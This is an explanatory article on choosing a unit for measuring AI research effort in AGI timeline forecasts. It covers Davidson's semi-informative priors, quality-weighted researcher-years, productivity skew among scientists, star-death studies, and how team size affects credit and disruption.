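# Individuals, teams, organizations or engineering capacity as the unit for measuring AI research effort

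## Why a count of AI research effort needs a unit

Research effort in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that goes into making AI systems more capable. People who study technological progress try to measure this effort so they can compare it with results. The usual unit is the researcher-year, or one person doing research for one year. Economists make similar measurements in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the rate of progress in several technologies with the research behind it, and found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

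For AI, the count is also useful for forecasting. Nobody knows how much work it takes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. But researchers have worked towards it since 1956, and their effort so far without success is some evidence of how hard the goal is. To use that evidence, a forecaster has to say how much effort there has been and how fast it is growing, and both answers depend on what the forecaster counts. A few scientists produce far more than the rest, large teams build the leading systems, and the companies that employ them spend heavily on computing power, so counting people is only one option.

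### Trials and failures

The best-known forecast of this type is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson considers someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He estimates the probability that this person should give to AGI by some later date.

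Davidson cuts the effort into chunks and calls each chunk a trial. Every trial has the same chance of producing AGI, but nobody knows that chance, so the forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never yet happened, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, that comes to 1 in 66. The trouble lies at the beginning. Before any failures the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work, and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research goal. Davidson therefore swaps the opening 50% for a much lower "first-trial probability". His central value for a year of work is 1 in 300, which he bases on how other ambitious technologies and research goals have fared. The estimated chance for the next trial is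 then

1 / (N + n/s)

where N is the inverse of the first-trial probability (here 300), n is the number of failures so far, and s sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the opening guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain-language guide to the report, has a worked example: 100 failures turn an opening guess of 1 in 100 into 1 in 200 if s is 1, but only into 1 in 110 if s is 10. Davidson mostly uses 1. After 64 failed years his 1 in 300 has become 1 in 364.

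All of this leaves open what a trial is. Davidson works with three definitions:

- a calendar year of sustained AI research;
- a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far;
- a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system (compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems).

The definition of a trial determines how many trials have failed so far and how many are still to come. If a trial is a calendar year, there is one per year. If it is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, there are about ten per year when the total grows by 11% a year, and about four when it grows by 4.3%. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years doubled Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, from about 4% to 8%.

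Those percentages are now badly out of date. By December 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), stood at a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Davidson also deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, and he concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, because AGI had no real chance of arriving in 1957. He argues that a different probability curve with the same inputs would probably change the answer by less than a factor of two. If he is right, the forecast depends mainly on the inputs. In his sensitivity tests the first-trial probability matters most, but the growth of research effort matters too, and it is the input that should be measurable.

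### The equation behind the researcher-year trial

Why a 1% increase, and not simply one more researcher-year? Davidson's reasoning starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of AI researchers working at that moment, and δ is a constant that converts their work into progress. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new research. Earlier progress makes today's researchers more productive if φ is above zero and makes their work harder if φ is below zero, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

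Davidson adds two assumptions. The first is that φ is less than 1. Through the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, and with φ at 1 or above the rate should have sped up. The second is that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. That is a way of being very unsure: the distance still to go could be a factor of two or a factor of ten thousand. Now let R be the total of all researcher-years to date. Solving the equation gives

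A = k × R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where k is another positive constant. A 1% rise in R always multiplies A by 1.01^m, whatever size R had before. If φ is 0.5, for example, then m is 2, and 1% more researcher-years brings technology that is 2.01% better. Each 1% rise in R therefore carries the same chance of AGI, which is exactly what a trial requires.

Davidson also tried the simpler definition, one trial per researcher-year, and rejected it. It fits the equation only if φ is exactly 1, for which he sees no empirical support. In a growing field, it also concentrates the probability of success around one particular period. And a forecaster who used it would think success in the next year just as likely after a thousand years of growing but unsuccessful effort as at any earlier time.

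This model includes people only through L and R. L is the number of researchers, and R is that number summed over years, so ten people working for one year count as much as one person working for ten. Davidson notes that this ignores any benefit from spreading research over calendar time. He considered raising L to a power below 1, to allow for researchers who get in one another's way, and reports that his results would not change. Even that version adjusts only for the number of researchers. It still treats them as interchangeable and leaves out the machines they work with.

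### Headcounts, weights and growth rates

A total of researcher-years that counts every person the same is a headcount measure. It does not account for productivity skew, the pattern in which a small share of researchers produces a large share of the output. The obvious fix is to multiply each person's researcher-years by a quality weight that reflects how productive that person is. Someone with a weight of 3 then adds three units to the total for each year of work.

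Davidson wanted the average growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality", but none of the sources he reviewed reported it. The proxies he found ranged from 3% to 21% a year. The highest was growth in attendance at the largest AI conferences between 2011 and 2018. Data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showed AI publications growing by 9% a year since 1980 but by only 3% a year over the last decade of the series. He chose a figure from the AI Index 2019, a statistical yearbook of the field, which reported that the number of peer-reviewed papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. This falls well short of what he wanted, because it counts papers instead of researchers and gives every paper equal weight.

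To judge whether AI research was growing unusually fast, Davidson compared it with a normal rate of 4.3% a year, taken from Bloom and colleagues' measure of the growth of American research since the 1930s. They divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the "effective" number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a headcount. A researcher who earns half as much counts half as much, and spending on equipment also enters the total. The benchmark and the AI figure are therefore also mismatched because only the benchmark weights researchers by quality, using pay as the measure.

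The gap would matter if the typical AI researcher had become more or less able over the period. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings data to estimate who chooses a research career, and concluded that average ability in research at large fell substantially as the workforce expanded. AI may not have followed the same path. Its growth could have pulled in weaker recruits, or drawn strong ones away from other fields.

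It is worth being exact about when weights make a difference, because much of the intuitive case for them fails here. Suppose that the right weights turn every total R into c × R, where c is a constant. Then the percentage increase is

(c × ΔR) / (c × R) = ΔR / R

and c drops out. The number of trials is the same as before. Skew alone, however extreme, therefore gives no reason to change the count. If the top 1% of researchers produced a third of the results in 1970 and a third in 2020, and the average weight stayed put, the weighted total is just the headcount in different units. What matters is drift. The growth rate of weighted effort is roughly the growth rate of the headcount plus the growth rate of the average weight, so a headcount rising by 11% a year with an average weight falling by 2% a year gives weighted growth of about 9%.

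Counting teams, companies or machines instead of people changes the forecast only if their total grows at a different rate. The exception is when a forecaster sets the first-trial probability by looking up how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took, an option Davidson mentions. That comparison depends on the amount of effort, not only its growth rate, so a constant factor that applied to AI alone would no longer cancel.

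Drift can also affect the forecast indirectly. Davidson converted research effort into compute using OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to 5.5 doublings of compute. If quality-adjusted effort had grown at half the 11% rate, the same arithmetic would give about 10 doublings.

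### Four candidate units, and what a unit has to do

There are four candidate units. The first is the individual, which means adding up researcher-years weighted by quality. The second is the team, on the view that results come from a group working together and cannot be divided among its members. The third is the organization, since a company or laboratory supplies the management, data and accumulated know-how that its staff rely on. The fourth is engineering capacity, the combined ability of an organization's staff, software agents, infrastructure and compute to build, run and analyse experiments. Davidson moved slightly towards this last unit by suggesting, as future work, a trial that combines labour and compute in a single formula.

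A good unit makes the effort of two groups together equal the sum of their separate efforts. Researcher-years do this by definition, but a count of teams needs adjustment because it gives a team of five the same weight as a team of five hundred.

The unit also has to be measurable, and even a plain headcount can be hard to measure reliably. *The elephant in the room* (2016), a paper on the evaluation of universities, points out that data on research inputs are often missing or poor and countries would first need common standards for who counts as a researcher. The study of Italian universities in *National research assessment exercises* (2018) starts from the number of researchers and then accounts for their relative cost. It does not adjust for the hours each scientist spends on research because no such data exist, and pay is often the only measure available for weighting a headcount.

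More relevant units of research effort tend to be harder to measure. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research, but he settled for the compute used in the largest single project because he could measure and forecast it. He faced the same trade-off when he asked what would follow if the search for AGI had begun in 5000 BC. Ancient years plainly should count less than modern ones, so he weighted each year by world population, by economic growth, or by technological progress in the leading countries, and remarked that each successive weight was more relevant but less certain. The choice of weight didn't matter much in that case, because all three reduced nearly 7,000 years to between 139 and 220 trials.

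A unit must also keep its meaning over decades. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, cautions that a change in patent law can change the number of patents without any change in research. Pay has a milder form of the same weakness. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so a graduate's wage would no longer buy the same ability. They repeated their calculations with national income per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

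Last, the unit has to track progress, so when effort measured in that unit rises, technology should advance as the research equation predicts. Erdil and colleagues describe several ways a unit can fail this test. A count of researchers can miss other causes of progress, such as the growing compute that software researchers use for experiments. A count can also be too narrow or too broad. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from almost nothing. For AI, the choice would be between the staff of a few leading companies and everyone who publishes on the subject.

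The best unit is the one that makes the equation fit the record of progress most closely, but the data can rarely identify it. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort passes even the minimal test of predicting progress better than an equation in which effort has no influence. The choice between individuals, teams, organizations and engineering capacity therefore has to rest on more direct evidence about who and what produces research results.

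## The case for weighting individual researchers by quality

The oldest direct evidence about who produces research results comes from counting papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that among 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, the number with N papers fell roughly as 1/N². For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and only one with ten. Far larger samples are similarly skewed. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, cites an analysis of more than 15 million scientists active between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% published every year, but they produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

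If these figures are right, it seems odd to count every researcher-year equally. When a field loses one of its most productive people and gains one of its least productive, headcount stays the same even though the field has lost a good part of its capacity.

### Adding up weighted researcher-years

The remedy is a weighted sum:

E = Σ qᵢ × tᵢ

Here E is total effort, tᵢ is the number of years person i spent on research, and qᵢ is that person's quality weight. A headcount measure is the special case where every q equals 1.

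Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each work for one year, and ten of them produce half the output. Scaling the weights to average 1 makes the weighted total 100, the same as the headcount. The top ten share 50 units, so each has a weight of 5. The other ninety share the remaining 50, so each has a weight of about 0.56, one-ninth that of a top researcher.

If the field now hires 100 more ordinary researchers, headcount doubles but weighted effort rises only from 100 to about 156. If it instead hires ten more people as good as its best, headcount rises by 10% and weighted effort by 50%. Such differences would directly affect Davidson's forecast, because doubling total researcher-years produces about 70 of his 1% trials, while a 56% increase produces about 44.

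The weights also change comparisons between groups at a given time. A company that employs five of the top ten researchers gets 25 units of effort from those five alone, as much as a rival gets from 45 ordinary researchers.

### Why a few people produce so much

William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, proposed an explanation in 1957. While managing a research group at Bell Labs, he had begun to wonder how much his colleagues differed in productivity, and he collected publication records from national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. A few people had published many times more than the average.

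Most human performance is nothing like this. In the men's 100 metres final at the 2016 Olympics, a tenth of a second separated first place from third. Shockley's idea was that a published paper depends on many separate abilities. A researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, show the determination to submit the paper, and make the changes that referees ask for. Failure at any of these eight hurdles means no paper, so the chances of clearing them multiply:

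output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Modest advantages then compound. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight abilities produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much. Someone who is twice as good at three of them and equal at the rest produces eight times as much. If the abilities are independent, output roughly follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution of output then has a long tail of very productive people, as it did in Shockley's records.

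The factor of 26 is an illustration, and an extreme one. If one person in four had a 50% edge at any given hurdle, and the hurdles were independent, only about one person in 65,000 would have that edge at all eight. The real number of separate abilities may also be smaller. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reworked Shockley's data on the assumption that each ability is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best possible researcher then produces 2ⁿ times the average, where n is the number of abilities. At Los Alamos, 161 staff had published 258 papers in four years, and more than a third of them had published nothing. Three abilities fitted that record closely, with a ceiling of about 13 papers per person. (Zener was pleased with the number three, having told students for years that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.)

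With three abilities instead of eight, a 50% edge in each multiplies output by 3.4 rather than 26. Output would still be heavily skewed. Under Zener's assumptions, the best tenth of the staff would write about 38% of the papers, compared with half in the example above.

Shockley's records came from large laboratories, and Zener describes the records as covering government, industry and universities. So productivity is skewed even among researchers who have the colleagues and equipment of a big organization, not only among lone scholars. Shockley also noticed that the best-paid staff earned at most 50% to 100% more than their peers, which suggests that weights based on pay, like those of Bloom and colleagues, miss much of the skew.

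Counting papers is a crude way to weight researchers, however. In some fields, laboratory technicians appear as authors on hundreds of papers though no one credits them with the ideas, and a trivial paper counts as much as a breakthrough.

### Talent multiplied by luck

A better weight would reflect how much a person's work matters and would separate skill from luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to do this for 2,887 physicists with publishing careers of at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

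That looks like pure luck, so they first tested a model in which every paper, whoever wrote it, draws its impact from the same distribution. It failed. Physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have the biggest hits, in a way that the lottery could not reproduce. The model that did fit has two factors:

impact of a paper = Qᵢ × p

The luck factor p varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone, while Qᵢ is specific to the scientist and stays fixed for the whole career. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 needs to write at least 100 papers before the best can be expected to collect 30 citations. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers can be expected to collect 250. Doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the first scientist's best paper, but more than 50 to the second's. If progress depends on rare, very good results, more work by average researchers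 is a poor substitute for work by the best ones, and this is perhaps the strongest argument against a headcount measure.

Q also looks stable enough to serve as a weight. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers, and in 95.1% of cases the difference was no bigger than chance would produce. Twenty papers are enough to estimate it with an error below 10%. It was better than total citations or paper counts at identifying Nobel laureates, and leaving out any single collaborator changed it little.

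The estimated spreads imply that Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation in (log) impact between papers, and luck for the rest. But luck averages out over a career. A scientist's expected total impact is Q multiplied by their number of papers, and on the same estimates the top tenth of physicists would account for about a third of the combined impact of all the physicists. The estimates leave out people who left academia early, so the spread among everyone who ever tried research is probably wider.

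Other data also show that productivity persists. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) sorted 320,564 scientists with at least 25 years of publishing experience into tenths by productivity at each stage of their careers. Half of those in the top tenth stayed there, compared with the one in ten expected by chance. Moves from the bottom to the top or the reverse happened in at most 1% of cases.

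None of this proves that the lasting factor is ability. Success brings money, students and attention, which make further success easier. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how Q depends on a scientist's education or institution, and that their mathematics would be the same if Q stood for something other than talent. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that talent may not be needed to explain why some authors have many highly cited papers. He starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, and shows that an upgraded version could also explain this pattern.

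The most recent test comes from software, which is closer to the daily work of AI research than physics papers are. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of programmers' contributions by how many other software packages came to depend on them. They then tested whether two works by the same person were less similar in impact the further apart they came in that person's career. A permanent trait should keep even distant works similar, while momentum from an earlier success should fade. In their main analysis, the permanent part explained only about a fifth of the persistence. Their method probably understates the permanent part, because it includes the many works with no measurable impact, which were the majority. But they decline to call it ability, since other research shows that programmers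 judge contributions partly by the author's visible identity and country.

In a measure of research effort, a weight that reflects a researcher's talent still applies when they move, but one that reflects a famous employer or a head start may not.

### What collaborators lose when a star dies

Even a perfect score for a person's own papers would leave out how much that person helps other researchers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures this using the sudden deaths of star scientists. It is usually hard to tell whether a star makes collaborators better or simply chooses good ones, but a sudden death removes the star for reasons unrelated to the collaborators' work.

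Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen for funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar distinctions. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 at the age of 67 or younger while still active in research. The researchers excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 stars had written papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty, about 47 per star. The researchers matched nearly every coauthor with a scientist of similar age and publication record whose own star collaborator had not died, and compared how the output of the two groups changed.

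After a star's death, collaborators' output fell by about 8%, weighting each paper by how often articles in its journal are cited. Part of that fall is automatic, because the star can no longer write joint papers. But their output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%. The decline became clear three or four years after the death and showed no sign of recovery. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned made-up dates of death to the controls, they found no effect, as expected.

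Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the cause of these losses. If stars helped mainly by steering grants, the collaborators of stars with ties to funding panels should have suffered more, but they did not. Working at the same institution as the star or having recently published with them also made little difference. Losses were larger among collaborators who worked on closely related topics, and there was weaker evidence of larger losses when the star had been heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that collaborators lost a source of ideas, though the study could not rule out the star's influence over journal editors. Si and Wang (2026) reach a compatible result with a new measure of intellectual distance. After an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, high-quality output fell significantly only among partners whose work was intellectually close.

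A 5% loss for each of 47 collaborators adds up to the independent output of roughly two and a half average collaborators. Weighting researchers by their own papers gives the star no credit for this output and gives the collaborators too much, since part of what they publish under their own names depends on the star. On this evidence, the best researchers deserve higher weights than their publication lists suggest.

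Stars may hold other researchers back as well as help them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracks whole fields after a star scientist died. The star's collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader. If so, the loss to collaborators overstates the loss to science, and the right weight for a star could be higher or lower than the star's own papers imply.

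### Stars inside inventing teams

Studies of stars' deaths measure what colleagues lose without a star, but not what the star would lose without the colleagues. *Stars in Their Constellations* (Mindruta, Bercovitz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses, using 555 inventions that scientists at an American university disclosed between 1988 and 1999. An invention disclosure is a legal document, so people are less likely to be named on one as a favour than on a paper. The 1,003 scientists included 30 stars, all in the top 5% worldwide by citations.

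*Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?* (Mindruta, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports estimates of how much research impact each collaboration would lose if the next-best available match replaced either the star or the rest of the team. The star was harder to replace in 14.3% of collaborations and the team in 9.5%. Neither dominated in the remaining three-quarters.

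Supporters of individual weights can point out that some stars were irreplaceable, and that stars dominated more often than their teams did. But strong leaders tended to work with strong collaborators, which makes it hard to say whose quality a good result reflects. According to the abstract of *Stars in Their Constellations*, the most valuable collaborations were those in which both sides had rare qualities and neither dominated. Giving the star a high weight in such a case credits them with value that depends on having the right partners.

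### AlexNet and the Transformer

One vivid example is from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest with a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers). The network, now known as AlexNet, left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

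Five years later eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other word. It became the basis of nearly all large language models. The two papers had eleven authors between them. A headcount measure values their work the same as equal time spent by any other eleven people working on AI, which seems absurd if their work redirected everybody else's.

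One objection is that people remember the papers that worked. Many other small groups were trying ideas in the same years, and with enough attempts a few would have succeeded spectacularly even if all the researchers had been equally able. The model of Sinatra and colleagues supports this objection, because a single hit may come from a high Q or a lucky p, and only a series of good results can show which.

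Other researchers were also close behind. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks trained on graphics cards. Attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, dates from 2014 work on machine translation, and a month before the Transformer paper appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that had also dropped the older, word-by-word type of network. If a rival would have reached the same result a year later, the authors' contribution was to bring it forward by a year, which is valuable but worth much less than everything the field has since built on it.

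Defenders of quality weights can reply that some of these authors succeeded more than once. Sutskever later co-wrote an influential 2014 paper on translating one sequence of words into another. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors, also led a 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each input and have since become common in large models. Repeated success is harder to attribute to luck, though both men also benefited from their colleagues and computers at Google. The Transformer paper gives no basis for weighting its authors differently, since they wrote that they had contributed equally and listed their names in random order.

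### Four assumptions in the formula

To use E = Σ qᵢ × tᵢ as a measure of AI research effort, a forecaster has to assume four things.

1. **Contributions add up.** One person with a weight of 5 contributes as much as five people with a weight of 1, and each person's contribution is the same whoever else is on the project.
2. **Skill is portable.** The weight belongs to the person, so a researcher who moves to another employer takes it along, and the total for the field does not change.
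3. **Skill is measurable.** Papers, citations, pay or the judgement of colleagues reveal each person's weight closely enough, even for people whose employers keep their work secret.
4. **The distribution of skill is stable.** Nobody has measured every AI researcher since 1956, so the forecaster has to apply weights estimated from one group and period to others.

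## The case for counting teams

A weighted sum of researcher-years treats each person's contribution as separate from everyone else's. That was more plausible in 1955, when the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors, than in 2000, when it had 3.5. Over the same period, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences, and from 19% to 57% even in mathematics, which needs no expensive equipment. The average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000. The arts and humanities were the only area where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

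These figures cover 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and the same records show that teams' citation advantage grew. In 1955 a team-written paper in science and engineering drew 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper, and by 2000 it drew 2.1 times as many. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage by only 5% to 10%. In the 1950s solo authors were more likely than teams to write a paper that nobody cited, but also more likely to write the most cited papers. By the end of the century, a team-written paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect at least 1,000 citations.

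Groups now produce most of the very influential results, but these figures don't prove that working in a team makes a researcher more productive. Teams may attract better people or more money. A typical team paper has more than three authors but only 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, so it earns fewer citations per author, although team members can spread their time over more papers.

The average number of authors per paper has also risen in machine learning. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. Between 2000–2004 and 2020–2024, the average rose from 2.5 to 4.5 in the general AI category and from 3.1 to 5.1 in web search and information retrieval. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a rise from 2.53 in 2000 to 4.32 in 2024 for papers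 on language processing. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, the average roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) attributes part of that increase to broader ideas about who deserves to be an author.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who helped to document the shift to teams, attributes it to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that newcomers have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. Furman and Gaule (2013), in *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science*, conclude that researchers therefore need more training before they can contribute, and that each masters a smaller part of the field. A problem that spans several specialities then needs several people.

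Sharing costly equipment is another reason to work together. But mathematicians and social scientists have moved to teams almost as fast as laboratory scientists, which suggests that equipment is not the main cause. (Cheaper communication may be, and it would have affected every field.)

Specialization makes it hard to assign weights to individuals. Suppose a project needs an expert in computer hardware and an expert in training algorithms, and is worth 10 units with both of them and nothing if either is missing. If each person's weight is what the project would lose without them, each expert gets 10, for a total of 20 on a project worth 10. Weights of 5 and 5 add up correctly, but they do not show what either person would produce alone or with a different partner.

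One objection to Jones's explanation is that new discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary, as the online essay *against the burden of knowledge* argues. Once astronomers had accepted that the planets go round the sun, they could replace circular orbits with ellipses without first mastering the elaborate geometry of the older system. Similarly, after AlexNet, newcomers to image recognition could skip much of the older craft of designing visual features by hand. But author lists kept growing, so either the reduction in what newcomers had to learn did not last, or AI teams grow for other reasons, such as the amount of engineering involved.

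### Who gets the credit for a joint paper

To give individuals weights, someone has to divide the credit for joint work. Imagine a paper with 100 citations and five authors, who did 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the work. A sixth researcher, working alone, has written a paper with 30 citations. Three common rules credit them as follows:

| Researcher | Full credit | Equal shares | Shares by contribution |
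|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Second author | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Third author | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Fourth author | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Fifth author | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Solo researcher | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 530 | 130 | 130 |

The solo researcher ranks last under full credit, first under equal shares, and second if credit is based on contribution. Full credit also counts 130 citations as 530. The talent score of Sinatra and colleagues, the best evidence for individual weights, still gives each physicist full credit for a paper's citations, however many coauthors it has.

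The choice of rule can even reverse a trend. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, compared computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv in 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. They use a simple identity:

papers per author (equal shares) = papers per author (full credit) / authors per paper

If each author gets full credit for a paper, the average author's yearly output rose from 1.54 papers to 2.36, an increase of 53%. If co-authors share the credit equally, it fell from 0.58 papers to 0.50, a drop of 15%, because the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.64 to 4.75. A forecaster who weighted people by their output would therefore find the average weight rising by about 3% a year with full credit and falling by about 1% a year with equal shares.

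Dividing credit by actual contribution sounds fairest, but it requires knowing who did what. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams Revealed Through 1.6 Million LaTeX Files*, estimated this from the source files of papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language many scientists use. LaTeX lets authors define their own shorthand commands, or macros, which they tend to reuse from one paper to the next. Pei and colleagues therefore treated a macro in a joint paper as a trace of any coauthor who had used it before. One two-author paper contained 8 macros from one physicist's earlier work and 40 from the other's, which gave shares of 1/6 and 5/6. The researchers estimated shares for 583,817 scientists and 730,914 papers.

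First authors generally contributed most, and more of their work went into technical sections such as methods and results. Last authors, who are usually senior, concentrated on introductions and discussions. In computer science, authors further down the list contributed less. Measuring each author's contribution as a single share therefore leaves out what kind of work they did, even though the person who had the idea and the person who made it work may each be indispensable.

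The estimates are rough. Pei and colleagues checked them against 469 contribution statements in journals. Of the people the method identified as writers, 87% had said they helped write the paper, and the method found 71% of those who said so. A comparison with editing histories covered only two papers. The method also misses newcomers with no earlier papers, and it measures the writing of equations, while much of the work in AI is writing code and running experiments, which leave no macros.

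Reputation is a poor substitute for contribution data. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (Yang, Ginther and Wu, 2025) compares the same contribution data with an estimate of who gets the credit. The estimate starts with equal shares, then shifts credit towards the coauthors whose other papers people cite alongside the paper. In two-person teams, first and last authors did almost the same amount of work, but the first author got 8% less credit. In teams of six, the first author did 42% more work than the last but got 13% less credit. A long career was a better predictor of getting the most credit than having done the most work.

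Prizes have the same problem. The average Nobel-winning paper had 1.5 authors in the early 1900s and 4.5 by 2016, but in both periods only about 1.1 of them won the prize. Weights based on citations, prizes or fame will therefore tend to overrate senior people, and the error grows as teams do. A forecaster can avoid this by counting the team's result once instead of dividing it among its members.

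### Does team size change the kind of research?

Perhaps a researcher's work also depends on how many people share it. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used an index of how far a piece of work displaces what came before it:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

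For a given paper, nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that purely develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that makes later authors stop citing earlier work.

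A low score does not mean poor research. Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for work in which his group created a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier. The group's 1995 paper on this work scores −0.58 because later papers that cite it nearly always cite the predictions too.

Wu and colleagues found that larger teams were less disruptive. Among solo papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. As teams grew from one member to 50, average disruptiveness fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software projects and 30 for patents. The decline persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person on teams of different sizes. If that is right, a researcher cannot be given a fixed weight, because the same person does different work in a pair than in a group of ten.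 Among academic fields, engineering and computer science were the exceptions to the decline. Wu and colleagues note that their database covered only journals, while these fields publish mainly at conferences. The result for papers is therefore weak evidence about AI research.

The pattern may also come from the index rather than the teams. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) points out that reference lists have grown. The average article in *Nature*, for example, had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When a paper lists more references, more later papers cite at least one of them, so nₖ rises and D shrinks towards zero whether or not the research is original. Petersen and colleagues allowed for such changes in a regression on 7.8 million articles and found that team size had a tiny effect, which turned positive at eight or more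 coauthors.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis counted citations for only five years. Other scientists often take a decade or more to notice small teams' work, and when Lin, Li and Wu counted citations for ten years or longer, they again found that team size had a negative effect on disruption. Wu is also the lead author of the 2019 paper.

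In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie showed that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from papers until every team size had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size. This held for every citation window from two years to thirty, so a short window cannot explain the reversal. But deleting references also changes which earlier work a paper appears to build on, and Huang and Xie treat the exercise as a test of the disruption index, not as proof that adding people causes disruption.

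They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. It rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than D does.

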